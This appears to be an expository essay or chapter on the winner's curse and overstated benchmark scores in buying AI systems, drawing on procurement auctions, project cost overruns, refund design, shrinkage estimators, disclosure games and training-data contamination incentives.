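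Bidders for Italian public works offered a discount from a maximum price the authority set. For contracts below about €5 million, the authority had to discard the highest discounts and choose the firm whose discount was just below a kind of trimmed average. Every firm tried to guess what the others would guess, so the outcome resembled a lottery. After a case of collusion became public in 2003, the city of Turin switched to accepting the highest discount that its officials found credible. The surrounding county did the same two months later. The central government then challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006.

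Decarolis measured how results changed in Turin between 2000 and 2006 and subtracted the change at similar authorities that kept the old rule. The data cover simple jobs, mostly roadwork, with maximum prices between €300,000 and €5 million. The table gives the main estimates from a manuscript version, Decarolis (2013).

| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | up 12 to 14 points | up about 8 points |
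| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | up 4 to 7 points | about a third of the city's rise, not significant |
| Delay, as a share of the planned duration | up 19 to 39 points | about a third of the city's rise, not significant |
| Days between opening the bids and naming a winner | up 24 to 34 | up 35 to 59 |

The city saved about €180,000 per contract when it made the award. It then lost a third to a half of that through higher final payments, according to the manuscript's main estimates, or at least half according to the published abstract. Neither figure includes the cost of the delays.

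The county saved less at first but lost less afterward, probably because it checked bids more thoroughly. Italian authorities can ask a low bidder to justify its prices, and they rejected the highest discount in about 10% of auctions under the new rule. Decarolis concludes that this screening prevents the worse performance but gives up about a third of the initial savings and delays the award. Because the comparison covers only two authorities, screening is a plausible but unproved explanation for the county's results. The county also had less money to cover overruns, which gave it another reason to be careful. Some of the fall in prices may reflect the end of collusion, since firms had rigged bids under the old rule.

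The data can't show why the winners did worse. Some may have underestimated their costs. Others may have gambled, because a firm that loses little by defaulting can offer a price that covers its costs only if everything goes well. Decarolis points out that a few such firms can make everyone else bid lower too. AI vendors face similar pressure when a rival's score is more overstated than theirs.

AI buyers can also face something like a cost overrun if a system reaches its reported score only at a more expensive setting than they planned to use.

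### Projects that look best on paper

Governments also choose between whole projects using forecasts that the projects' promoters supply. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, argues that this favors the worst projects. In his account, the projects with the most underestimated costs and the most overestimated benefits look best on paper, other things being equal, so they win funding and later have the largest cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. Of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, nine in ten cost more than planned. Overruns averaged 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Rail lines also attracted only about half the passengers forecast.

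Flyvbjerg attributes the errors mainly to deliberate misrepresentation. He argues that if the mistakes were honest, forecasts would be too high as often as too low, and would have improved over the 70 years his cost data cover. He also cites interviews in Britain, in which a planner said they knew a budget was too low but found it hard to tell politicians, because a higher figure would have hurt the chances of national funding.

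Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that the statistical part of this argument fails. Even if forecasts are right on average across all proposals, the winner's curse makes them too optimistic for the ones governments choose to build. To see how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 proposals with the best forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast. With a standard deviation of 50%, they cost about 30% more. Stricter selection increased the overruns. When only a tenth of a larger pool won funding and errors had a standard deviation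 of 40%, the winners cost almost 40% more than forecast.

Twenty-one earlier studies had found average overruns between zero and 50%, so selection alone could account for most of the observed overruns. It could also explain why forecasts never seemed to improve, since forecasters who are right on average across all proposals have no general bias to correct. But selection fits Flyvbjerg's road data less well. Traffic on new roads averaged 9.5% above forecast, whereas if governments had favored roads with high traffic forecasts, traffic should have fallen below forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau also accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, but they argue that an average overrun doesn't prove it, and the interviews are better evidence.

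Later work has not settled how much of the overruns is due to bias and how much to selection. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) extended the data to 2,062 public investments and found average cost overruns from 24% for roads to 85% for dams, while benefits fell only 6% short on average. They still consider bias the main problem, but concede that choosing the most promising proposals would produce some of this pattern even if every estimate were honest. They add that the effect is hard to measure because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost.

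*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) calls the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that ignores how agencies procure large projects. It also proposes measuring overruns from the budget at the time of the contract, which usually gives smaller figures than measuring from the budget at the time of the decision to build. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replies that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but that measuring from the earlier one shows whether the people who chose the project were well informed. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) disagrees and still attributes the original findings to methodological artifacts.

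The argument about baselines also applies to AI purchases. A vendor may correct its score after a buyer chooses the system but before they sign a contract. The corrected score is the fair one for judging what the vendor promised, but the buyer chose the system based on the original score.

In the Swedish simulations, projects chosen by forecast had much higher ratios of benefits to costs than randomly chosen ones, even when the forecasts were very noisy. This may be the most useful result for a buyer. It matches the ten-vendor example, and both assume that the errors are unrelated to quality.

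### Scoring quality as well as price

An agency that dislikes the results of lowest-price awards can give points for quality. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, models auctions in which each firm offers both a price and a level of quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula that it announces in advance. A simple formula would be

S = vQ − P

where Q is the promised quality, P is the price, and v is the credit for each unit of quality. Suppose Q is the percentage of a company's support requests that an AI system will resolve, and v is $10,000 per percentage point. A vendor that promises 80% for $300,000 scores 500,000. It beats a vendor that promises 76% for $280,000, which scores 480,000.

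Che finds that a buyer who can commit to a scoring formula should give quality less credit than it is worth to the buyer. This limits the extra profit the most efficient firm can make from its advantage over the others.

This works only if the winner has to deliver the quality it promised. Asker and Cantillon (2010) explicitly assume this in a similar model, where quality is "contractible", meaning the buyer can write it into an enforceable contract. They use highway repair as an example and find that, under this condition, scoring auctions do better than bargaining.

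Without enforcement, the losing vendor in the example could raise its promise from 76% to 83% at no cost and win with a score of 550,000. It could then raise its price by up to $50,000 without falling behind. Each point of overstatement would be worth $10,000 to the vendor. An AI buyer rewards overstatement in much the same way when it plugs published benchmark scores into a scoring formula.

### Turning a score into a promise

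A published benchmark score is usually not a contractual promise. Software contracts commonly state that the signed text replaces anything the vendor said earlier, so a vendor that advertised 80% may owe nothing if the customer gets 72%. The buyer can change this by writing a required level of performance into the contract.

An acceptance test lets the buyer reject the system if it scores too low on agreed tasks. The test needs enough tasks to be fair. Suppose a vendor claims a pass rate of 80%, and the contract sets the minimum at 76%. With 500 fresh tasks, a system whose true pass rate is 80% will fail the test about 1% of the time, and one whose true rate is 72% will pass about 3% of the time. With 50 tasks, the first system will fail about 19% of the time and the second will pass about 32% of the time. Vendors would be right to resist tying a large payment to the shorter test.

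A system that passes an acceptance test may still perform worse later, because vendors update their models and customers' work changes. A performance warranty covers a longer period. The vendor commits to a minimum level of performance, the buyer or a third party measures the system at intervals, and the vendor gives a refund or credit when it falls short.

Exit rights let a buyer leave without penalty, which limits how long a wrong choice can last but doesn't compensate for poor performance. They are worth little to a company that has built its whole process around one vendor's product, because switching would be expensive. Sweeney (2026), a consultant, in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, recommends written exit terms, a cap on renewal prices and an agreed baseline before launch, but offers no evidence on how well such terms work. Short contracts also give buyers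 a chance to leave. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, reports hearing of many large companies that were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

### How large would a refund have to be?

A refund tied to measured performance compensates the buyer when a system performs worse than the vendor claimed. If the refund is large enough, it also removes the vendor's reason to overstate performance, which makes the buyer less likely to choose the wrong system.

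Suppose ten vendors compete for a sale that would earn the winner $400,000 in profit. Their honest scores would vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. One vendor has to decide how much to overstate before it knows its own score or its rivals'. If it wins, it must refund a fixed amount for each point its system falls short of the reported score. For now, assume that the buyer can measure the shortfall exactly.

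| Overstatement | Chance of winning | Expected profit, no refund | Refund of $50,000 per point | Refund of $110,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 points | 20% | $80,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
| 6 points | 34% | $136,000 | $34,000 | −$88,000 |

Without a refund, overstating by 3 points doubles the vendor's expected profit. A refund of $50,000 per point makes overstating by 6 points unprofitable, but overstating by 3 still pays. At $110,000 per point, the vendor's expected profit is highest when it reports its score honestly.

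The refund has to be this large because the vendor pays it only when it wins. The first point of overstatement raises the chance of winning by about 2.6 percentage points, which is worth about $10,300. An honest vendor wins one time in ten, so the refund must be about ten times that amount to cancel the gain. In general, the smallest refund per point that deters overstatement is

V m_n/σ_R

where V is the profit from the sale, and m_n and σ_R are the expected maximum and the standard deviation of reported scores, as before. With ten vendors this comes to $103,000 per point, but with two it is only $38,000. A credit worth a few percent of the fee would therefore do little to deter overstatement in a crowded market, though it would still compensate the buyer a little.

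Some vendors would still overstate their scores. A vendor that already knows its honest score is only average has almost no chance of winning without overstating. Even at $110,000 per point, its best policy is to overstate by about 2.5 points, which gives it a roughly 2% chance of winning.

Test scores also depend partly on luck, so if vendors owe refunds for low scores but earn no bonus for high ones, honest vendors will owe refunds for bad luck. If a system solves 80% of tasks, its score on 500 fresh tasks will fall short of 80% by an average of 0.7 points, counting the cases with no shortfall as zero. At $110,000 per point, that costs an honest vendor about $79,000. With 50 tasks it would cost about $248,000, more than half the profit. Vendors would raise their prices to cover this or decline to bid. Paying a bonus when the system beats its promised score offsets the refunds on average,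 but if the bonus rate is too high, vendors will profit from promising too little.

The test must also use new tasks, or a vendor whose score came from leaked answers will owe nothing.

Since a vendor publishes one score for everyone, a single buyer's refund clause is unlikely to change it. The buyer can instead ask each finalist what score it would guarantee in the contract on the buyer's own tasks, and rank the finalists by those scores. A vendor that knows its published score came from unusually favorable settings then has a reason to guarantee a lower one, so the buyer learns something it couldn't have learned from the announcement.

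### AI vendors that charge for results

Some AI vendors have started charging by results. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling customer support requests, and that Salesforce and other providers are moving toward similar pricing. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey of companies building AI products in which 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

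The best-documented example is Fin, a customer support agent from the software company Intercom. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolved, although it expected each one to cost $1.21. The company lost money at first and later made a normal software margin.

Under this kind of pricing, the vendor bears the cost of its own optimism. Suppose each conversation costs a vendor $0.60 to handle, whether or not the agent resolves it. If the agent resolves 60% of conversations, each paid resolution costs the vendor $1.00. If it resolves only 50%, the cost rises to $1.20, but the customer's price stays the same. A vendor that believed its own inflated test score would set its price too low and lose money, as an optimistic road contractor does if it can't renegotiate.

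Buyers still bear some of the risk. They have to deal with the requests the agent fails to resolve, and they may have passed over a better system. Their risk also depends on how the contract defines success. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) notes that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge for results but define them differently. If a vendor counts a conversation as resolved because the customer stopped replying, it may be charging for customers who gave up. The overstatement then moves from the benchmark score to the invoice, which the buyer can at least check against its own records.

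Under all these arrangements, the customer pays for completed work. None of them, as described, offers a refund if the system fails to reproduce a published benchmark score. They also work much better for tasks with results both sides can count, such as resolved support requests, than for legal research or software design, where it is harder to agree on whether the AI system has done the work well enough to earn its fee.

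### Why AI vendors are not road contractors

Unlike a road contractor, who builds each road once for one customer, an AI vendor sells the same system to many customers, so one buyer's bad experience can warn the rest. Outsiders can also retest both the system a buyer chose and the ones it turned down, often within days of getting access. Those tests would provide the kind of evidence that Flyvbjerg and Bester lack for rejected projects.

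A vendor that sells to thousands of companies and hopes to sell them its next model has more to lose from a discredited score than a contractor has from finishing one road late. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, write that reputation can be a powerful incentive for suppliers. They studied a firm that had awarded contracts on price alone, then announced that it would score suppliers' past performance on 136 measures and use the scores in awarding future contracts. AI buyers could do something similar by recording how far each vendor's earlier scores exceeded independent ones.

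An AI system is also easier to replace than a contractor in the middle of a job. A city with a half-finished road has little choice but to negotiate. A company that uses a model through a standard programming interface can sometimes switch to another in an afternoon, although one that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around a product may find switching as hard as the city does.

These protections depend on someone running the tests, and outsiders check only a small share of vendors' scores. Buyers have the most to gain from an enforceable promise when the product is specialized, few outsiders test it, and the vendor has little reputation to lose. Their position is then much like that of the city of Turin.

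## How much should a buyer discount a reported score?

Few vendors offer a refund when their system falls short of its benchmark score, so most buyers have to correct the score themselves. Subtracting the average vendor's overstatement corrects too little for the top-scoring vendor, whose score probably reflects more overstatement and luck than most.

### Shrinking a score toward the average

A better correction predicts true performance from the reported score. In the ten-vendor example both follow bell curves, so the best prediction is a straight line through their averages. If average true performance is μ_q and average overstatement is μ_b, the average reported score is μ_q + μ_b, and the line is

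expected q = μ_q + λ(R − μ_q − μ_b)

The slope λ = σ_q²/σ_R² is the reliability of the scores and comes from the same calculation as the earlier slope for overstatement. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the average.

If average true performance in the example is 70%, the average reported score is 73%. The winner reports about 82.2%, which is 9.2 points above that average. With λ = 0.44, the winner's expected true lead is 4.1 points, so the buyer should expect the system to score 74.1% on fresh tasks. Actual performance will vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

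The right discount is 3 points for a vendor that reports the average score of 73%, and it grows by 0.56 points with each extra point reported. For very low scores the discount becomes negative, so a buyer should expect a system with a reported 64% to score about 66%. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in league tables, where estimates are too high for top-ranked entries and too low for those at the bottom.

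The formula doesn't include the number of vendors, even though more vendors mean more inflation. The discount is a fixed share of the winner's reported lead, so it already grows as more vendors raise that lead. If the parameters are right, the buyer should expect no disappointment on average, whichever system it picks. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which combines an estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are, and call it "disciplined skepticism."

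*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains an exception using product experiments at Meta. Shrinkage needs no further adjustment for selection if a company tests many different changes and launches those with good results, but it does need one if the company tests a single change several times and counts only the successful tests. A vendor that runs a benchmark repeatedly and reports its best run is doing the latter, so the buyer has to include the gain from those extra runs in μ_b and σ_b.

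### What a uniform discount can change

If the buyer uses the same λ and μ_b for every vendor, the corrected scores rank the systems in the same order as the reported scores, so a buyer who would have chosen the wrong system will still choose it.

A uniform discount can still show that none of the systems is worth buying. Suppose a company's current system scores 72% on fresh tasks, each extra point is worth $10,000 to the company, and switching would cost $50,000. The gain from switching would be worth $102,000 at the winner's reported score of 82.2% but only $21,000 at the corrected score of 74.1%, so the company should keep its current system or negotiate a much lower price.

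### Different discounts for different vendors

Changing the ranking requires discounts that differ between vendors. Suppose average true performance is 80% and there is no common overstatement. One vendor reports 90%, but its scores have a reliability of only 0.3. Another reports 88% with a reliability of 0.8. The corrected scores are

80 + 0.3 × 10 = 83

80 + 0.8 × 8 = 86.4

The second system is the better purchase by 3.4 points. If true performance has a standard deviation of 4 points, these reliabilities correspond to errors with standard deviations of about 6 and 2 points. Even a perfect score would not be enough for the first vendor, which would need to report 101.3% to match the second. The first system still has about an 18% chance of being the better one.

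Vendors can also differ in how much they usually overstate their scores. If one vendor's tend to be 5 points too high, the buyer should subtract those 5 points first and then shrink what remains.

### Estimating the reliability

A puzzle in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how a buyer can sometimes estimate λ from the scores alone. One box is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50 gold coins. Each of nine other boxes has a label equal to its number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Which box is best?

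The dice alone would give the labels a variance of 66.5. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, so only about 5 of that seems to come from real differences between boxes. λ is therefore 5/71.5, or about 0.07. The labels average 48.6, so the box marked 60 should hold about 49.4 coins, and the box with 50 is the better choice. All nine uncertain boxes actually held 45.

This is a simple form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior, the expected distribution of true values, from data instead of assuming it. Mudd and colleagues use past experiments at Meta in a similar way. The method works because they know how noisy each experiment is. A buyer can calculate the noise due to sampling luck but not the error due to overstatement, and can't tell from published scores alone whether a wide spread comes from differences in quality or in exaggeration.

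The buyer therefore needs past cases with both a reported score and an independent one. If the independent tests used fresh tasks, the slope of a line predicting independent scores from reported ones is an estimate of λ. The slope's standard error is almost 0.2 with ten pairs like those in the ten-vendor example, and about 0.05 with 100 pairs.

Many independent tests use the vendor's own benchmark, which makes this slope too high because both scores include the same luck with the questions and any benefit from leaked answers. Even without leaks, the slope in the ten-vendor example would be (16 + 4)/36 = 0.56 instead of 0.44, and the buyer would estimate the winner's lead at 5.1 points instead of 4.1.

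### Using a vendor's record

The same pairs can show how much each vendor usually overstates, but a short record is also unreliable. Suppose lasting differences between vendors and differences between one vendor's releases each contribute a variance of 8 to overstatement. The average vendor overstates by 3 points, and one vendor's last four scores were 8 points too high on average. If the independent scores were accurate, this record has a reliability of 8/(8 + 8/4) = 0.8, and the buyer should expect the vendor's next score to be 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points too high. If the record were a single score that was 8 points too high, the estimate would be 5.5 points.

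Using four past scores from each of the ten vendors would raise the winner's expected true performance from 4.1 points above average to 4.5. Perfect knowledge of each vendor's habits would raise it only to 4.7, because a buyer can't learn from past scores what a vendor did differently this time. A buyer who could see true performance directly would get 6.2.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, objects to applying one average correction to every model because it would erase the differences between models that an audit is supposed to find. Jarmak also argues that publishing a corrected leaderboard would make uncertain estimates look more precise than they are. In one comparison that Jarmak cites, researchers rebuilt a question-answering test and ran 20 models on both versions. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public version, but Jarmak warns against using that figure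 to correct scores on coding tests.

Subtracting the same average correction from every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it still improves the estimate of what a buyer will get. Scores fell by an average of 2.1 points on GSM1k, a rebuilt arithmetic test. Subtracting 2.1 points from every old score would have reduced the typical (root-mean-square) gap between old and new scores from 3.3 points to 2.5.

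A buyer who discounts each model's score by its own measured drop is partly correcting for luck, because these drops have a reliability of only about 0.6. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points, which is 5.1 more than the average drop of 2.1. Counting only 0.6 of that excess gives a best estimate of 2.1 + 0.6 × 5.1, or about 5.2 points, for the gap without luck.

### Very high scores

Ordinary shrinkage reduces every lead by the same proportion. Mudd and colleagues worry that this would shrink a few genuinely exceptional results too much, so their method shrinks larger results by a smaller proportion, and the correction approaches zero for the most extreme ones.

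This could be a serious mistake for AI scores. The table applies three methods to the ten-vendor example. As in the earlier leak example, the last column assumes that each vendor has a 5% chance of gaining 25 points from leaked answers. Figures are in points above the average, and the averages exclude vendors with leaks.

| Reported lead | Ordinary shrinkage | Mudd and colleagues' method | Expected true lead if leaks are possible |
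|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 16.8 | −1.2 |

Meta can reasonably trust extreme results because the errors in its large experiments come from random variation and follow a bell curve. A buyer has much less reason to trust a very high test score, which may be the result of test questions leaking into the model's training data. The buyer should investigate such a score before applying any formula to discount it.

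### A correction that needs no prior

All of these methods depend on an estimate of how much true performance varies. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the winner's estimate without one. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Start with the bell curve of scores that the winning option could have received, given some assumed true value.
2. Remove the part of the curve below the runner-up's score, because the option would not have won with those scores.
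3. Find the true value for which the winner's actual score lies exactly in the middle of what remains, with half of the possible winning scores above it and half below.

The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The table shows how far it would fall below the winning score if each score had a standard error of 1.8 points, as on a 500-task test, and luck affected each score independently.

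| Lead over the runner-up | Points to subtract |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | less than 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |

A clear winner's score needs almost no correction for luck. After a narrow win, the correction is large but very imprecise, because a score just above the runner-up's is weak evidence of how good the winner is. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first calculates a wide range that contains the winner's true value at least 99.5% of the time, then applies the three steps within that range.

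They tried both methods on US neighborhoods chosen for their estimated effect on children from low-income families. Without correction, growing up in the chosen neighborhoods appeared to raise adult income by 12.25 percentile points compared with where families using housing vouchers typically lived. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.27 points and the basic method to 8.19. The average 95% interval was 3.58 points wide with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the basic one. Choosing by estimate still led to better neighborhoods, but by less than the uncorrected figure suggested.

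Andrews and colleagues also tested empirical Bayes on simulations based on the same data, assuming that true values followed a bell curve. Intervals that should have contained the true value about 95% of the time did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it where the bell curve fitted badly.

Another of their examples is a job-training program in San Jose, one of 13 sites in a trial. It raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, far more than the programs at the other sites did. When the government tried the approach at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The winner's curse explains almost none of the drop, because San Jose's lead was so large that correcting for the curse changed the original estimate by at most $3. Something about the program or its setting must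 have been different. Luck is also an unlikely explanation when an AI system with a large lead disappoints its buyer, so the vendor's choices and any differences in the buyer's work deserve attention first.

Like the bootstrap correction for leaderboards, these methods remove only luck.

### The UK government's standard discounts

Governments have used rougher corrections for years. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells British officials to adjust a project's estimated costs, benefits and duration for optimism. They should base the adjustment on data from past or similar projects, allow for what is unusual about the new one, and apply standard percentages only when they have no better data.

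HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists percentage increases for capital cost estimates, ranging from 2% to 24% for standard buildings and from 10% to 200% for equipment and development projects. The upper figures are averages from past projects at an early planning stage. They would raise a £10 million budget to £12.4 million for a standard building and £30 million for an equipment project.

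Buyers of AI systems could also set discounts by category, with a small discount for multiple-choice tests and a larger one for agent benchmarks, where vendors have more settings to choose from. They could reduce the discount for a vendor that publishes its prompts, scaffold and number of attempts. A discount for a whole category won't change the ranking of systems tested on the same benchmark, but reducing it for more open vendors could.

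The Treasury's averages already include the effect of selection, because only projects that went ahead have final costs. The same is true when a company averages how far the systems it bought fell short of their scores. In the ten-vendor market, that average would be 8.1 points, although the average vendor overstates by only 3. Subtracting 8.1 points from the next winner's score is reasonable, but shrinking the score as well would count the effect of selection twice. Subtracting 8.1 points from every vendor's score would make the average system look 5.1 points worse than it is.

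### Vendors that expect a discount

If buyers subtract 3 points from every reported score, a system whose vendor reports accurately looks 3 points worse than it is, so vendors who expect the discount have a reason to inflate. If inflation costs every vendor the same, they all inflate by the same amount and the buyer subtracts it. The adjusted scores and the ranking are then correct, but each vendor still has to spend money on inflation to avoid falling behind.

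Subtracting the same amount from every score stops working when vendors differ in how easily they can inflate their scores. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find that as the reward for a high score grows, the score reveals more about this "gaming ability" and less about quality. A benchmark may therefore become less useful to the few research teams that already relied on it when thousands of companies start using it to decide what to buy.

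Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model how a buyer should respond to overstated scores. In their model, overstatement is proportional to gaming ability and to the weight buyers give the score, which is how much each reported point raises their estimate of true performance. Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 4 points, and overstatement is unrelated to it and would have the same spread if buyers took each reported point at face value (a weight of 1). Suppose also that luck does not affect scores and that buyers always subtract the average overstatement.

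| Weight buyers use | Spread of overstatement | Weight the resulting scores justify | Typical error in buyers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.74 | 2.15 |
| 0.68 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

Buyers who take reported scores at face value do no better than those who ignore them. If they then look at the data and cut the weight they give the scores to 0.50, vendors inflate less, the scores become more reliable, and a higher weight seems justified. Repeated adjustments settle at 0.68, where buyers use the weight that the evidence supports.

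A buyer who can commit to a rule in advance should choose a weight of 0.59. Vendors then inflate less, and the scores they publish would justify a weight of 0.74. The buyer has to keep to 0.59 anyway, because vendors who expected a higher weight would inflate more. Committing gains only 0.1 points of accuracy in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger when systems whose scores are easy to inflate also tend to be worse. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is at most about a fifth below the one where adjustments settle.

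This advice suits a large government purchaser or a group of buyers more than a single company. A small buyer can't change how vendors prepare their scores, so it should use the weight the evidence supports. The rule has no effect if the buyer picks the vendor with the highest score, since multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves the order unchanged. It helps when the buyer weighs scores against price or its own test results. In a formula that credits vendors with $10,000 per reported point, a weight of 0.59 would reduce the reward for each point of overstatement to $5,900.

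The ability to game a benchmark is sometimes worth paying for, because a vendor that is good at tuning its system for a benchmark may also be good at tuning it for a customer. Frankel and Kartik find that their advice can reverse if the buyer cares enough about that skill.

### When contamination pays

The contamination game in *Gaperon*, described earlier in words, gives a similar reason to limit the weight on scores. With different letters for the parameters, a developer that contaminates its training data at level c, between 0 and 1, receives

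G(c − c̄) − Ac − Dp(c) − F

c̄ is the average contamination level among the vendor's rivals, and p(c) is the chance of getting caught at level c. G sets the size of the competitive reward, A the harm to general abilities, D the penalty and F the fixed cost. At the most profitable positive level, c*, slightly more contamination raises the expected penalty by as much as it raises the net reward, so Dp′(c*) = G − A. Contamination is worthwhile for the vendor if the net reward minus the expected penalty, (G − A)c* − Dp(c*), is at least F.

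Suppose G = 10, A = 4, D = 10 and F = 0.5, and the chance of getting caught is c². The best level of c is 0.3, and the gain of 0.9 exceeds the fixed cost. If identical developers all choose 0.3, each is 2.6 units worse off than if they had all stayed clean.

If buyers subtract the same amount from every score, developers gain as much as before from getting ahead of their rivals, so the discount deters nobody from contamination. But if buyers gave scores 20% less weight and this reduced G to 8, the most profitable level of contamination would fall to 0.2 and the gain to 0.4. That is less than the fixed cost, so contamination would stop. Buyers would then be tempted to trust the clean scores fully, which would make contamination profitable again.

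The Gaperon team decided not to remove test questions from its training data, partly because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers had not thoroughly removed them.

Contamination can also differ between developers who never consider it. Many use automatic filters to select high-quality training documents. The Gaperon team hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four filters. One popular filter, DCLM, put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. A developer that kept only the top 5% would make these leaked questions about 20 times as common in its data. The team's own filter did not noticeably favor the benchmark questions. Two developers could therefore start with the same web pages and report scores that are overstated by very different amounts.

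### What a missing score means

Vendors also choose which scores to publish, so a missing score is evidence. Frechette (2017) traces the standard model of disclosure to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. The model assumes that vendors can stay silent but can't publish a false score.

Suppose true scores on a benchmark are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. If buyers assume that a vendor that publishes no score is average, at 65%, every vendor above 65% gains by publishing. The remaining vendors average 52.5%, and once buyers realize this, every vendor above 52.5% publishes too. This continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers assume that any vendor that stays silent scored 40%.

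In practice, the lack of a published score is less damning because some vendors have never run the test. Suppose half of all vendors have no score, regardless of how good their systems are, and buyers can't tell which vendors these are. Vendors with a score will then publish it if it is above 60.7%, which is also the average that systems without a published score would get. If only one vendor in ten has no score, both figures fall to 52%. A missing result should therefore count heavily against a vendor if nearly every rival reports that benchmark, but very little if the benchmark is obscure.

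People tend to underestimate how unfavorable withheld information is. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin had one player decide whether to reveal a number to another, who then had to guess it. Players revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but without repeated feedback, many guessers were not skeptical enough when a number was withheld. Companies buying AI systems rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn the scores that vendors withheld.

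A published score can still be hard to interpret. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) found in an experiment that people may make a disclosure complicated in order to hide information. A vendor could do the same by reporting a weak result in an unusual format or under settings nobody else uses.

Asking every finalist for results on the same benchmarks also lets the buyer infer more from a missing score. A vendor can no longer excuse one by saying it never ran the test, unless the test is expensive or unsuitable for its product. If the request cuts the share of vendors with a genuine reason for not reporting a score from 50% to 10%, the expected score of a vendor that still doesn't report one falls from 60.7% to 52%. Any scores the vendors supply still need a discount, because the vendors ran the tests themselves.

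## How much does independent testing correct?

A discount corrects for the overstatement a buyer expects, not for what a particular vendor did this time. An independent test measures the delivered system directly. Suppose the buyer in the ten-vendor example runs all ten systems on 400 new tasks of the kind the benchmark samples, with neutral settings. If the systems solve about 80% of the tasks, each result has a standard error, σ_t, of 2 points and contains no overstatement. The system with the best test result is then better than average by

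m_n σ_q²/√(σ_q² + σ_t²) = 1.54 × 16/√20 = 5.5 points.

Choosing by reported scores gained 4.1 points, and perfect information would gain 6.2, so the test recovers about two-thirds of the points the buyer was losing through wrong choices.

Combining the reported scores with the test raises the gain only to 5.6 points. The error variance is 4 for the test and 20 for the reports. The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its error variance, so a point on the test counts five times as much as a reported point. A neutral test of 80 tasks would also have an error variance of 20, so the vendors' reports are about as informative as a test of that size.

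| Tasks in the test | Standard error | Gain from the test alone | Gain from test and reports | Excess in the winner's test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

A company that runs a 50-task pilot and ignores vendors' reported scores does worse than one that runs no pilot and trusts those scores. Small pilots are useful only alongside other evidence. The table assumes that each system's luck is independent. If the systems all attempt the same 400 tasks and their luck has a correlation of 0.5, the luck they share cancels out when their scores are compared, and choosing by the test alone gains 5.8 points.

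### The tested winner's score is still too high

Choosing the top scorer on a neutral test still produces a winner's curse. On 400 tasks, the highest-scoring of the ten systems scores about 6.9 points above average but is truly 5.5 points better, so the buyer should expect it to fall 1.4 points short of its score. The shrinkage formula, with λ now at 16/20, or 0.8, removes this excess on average.

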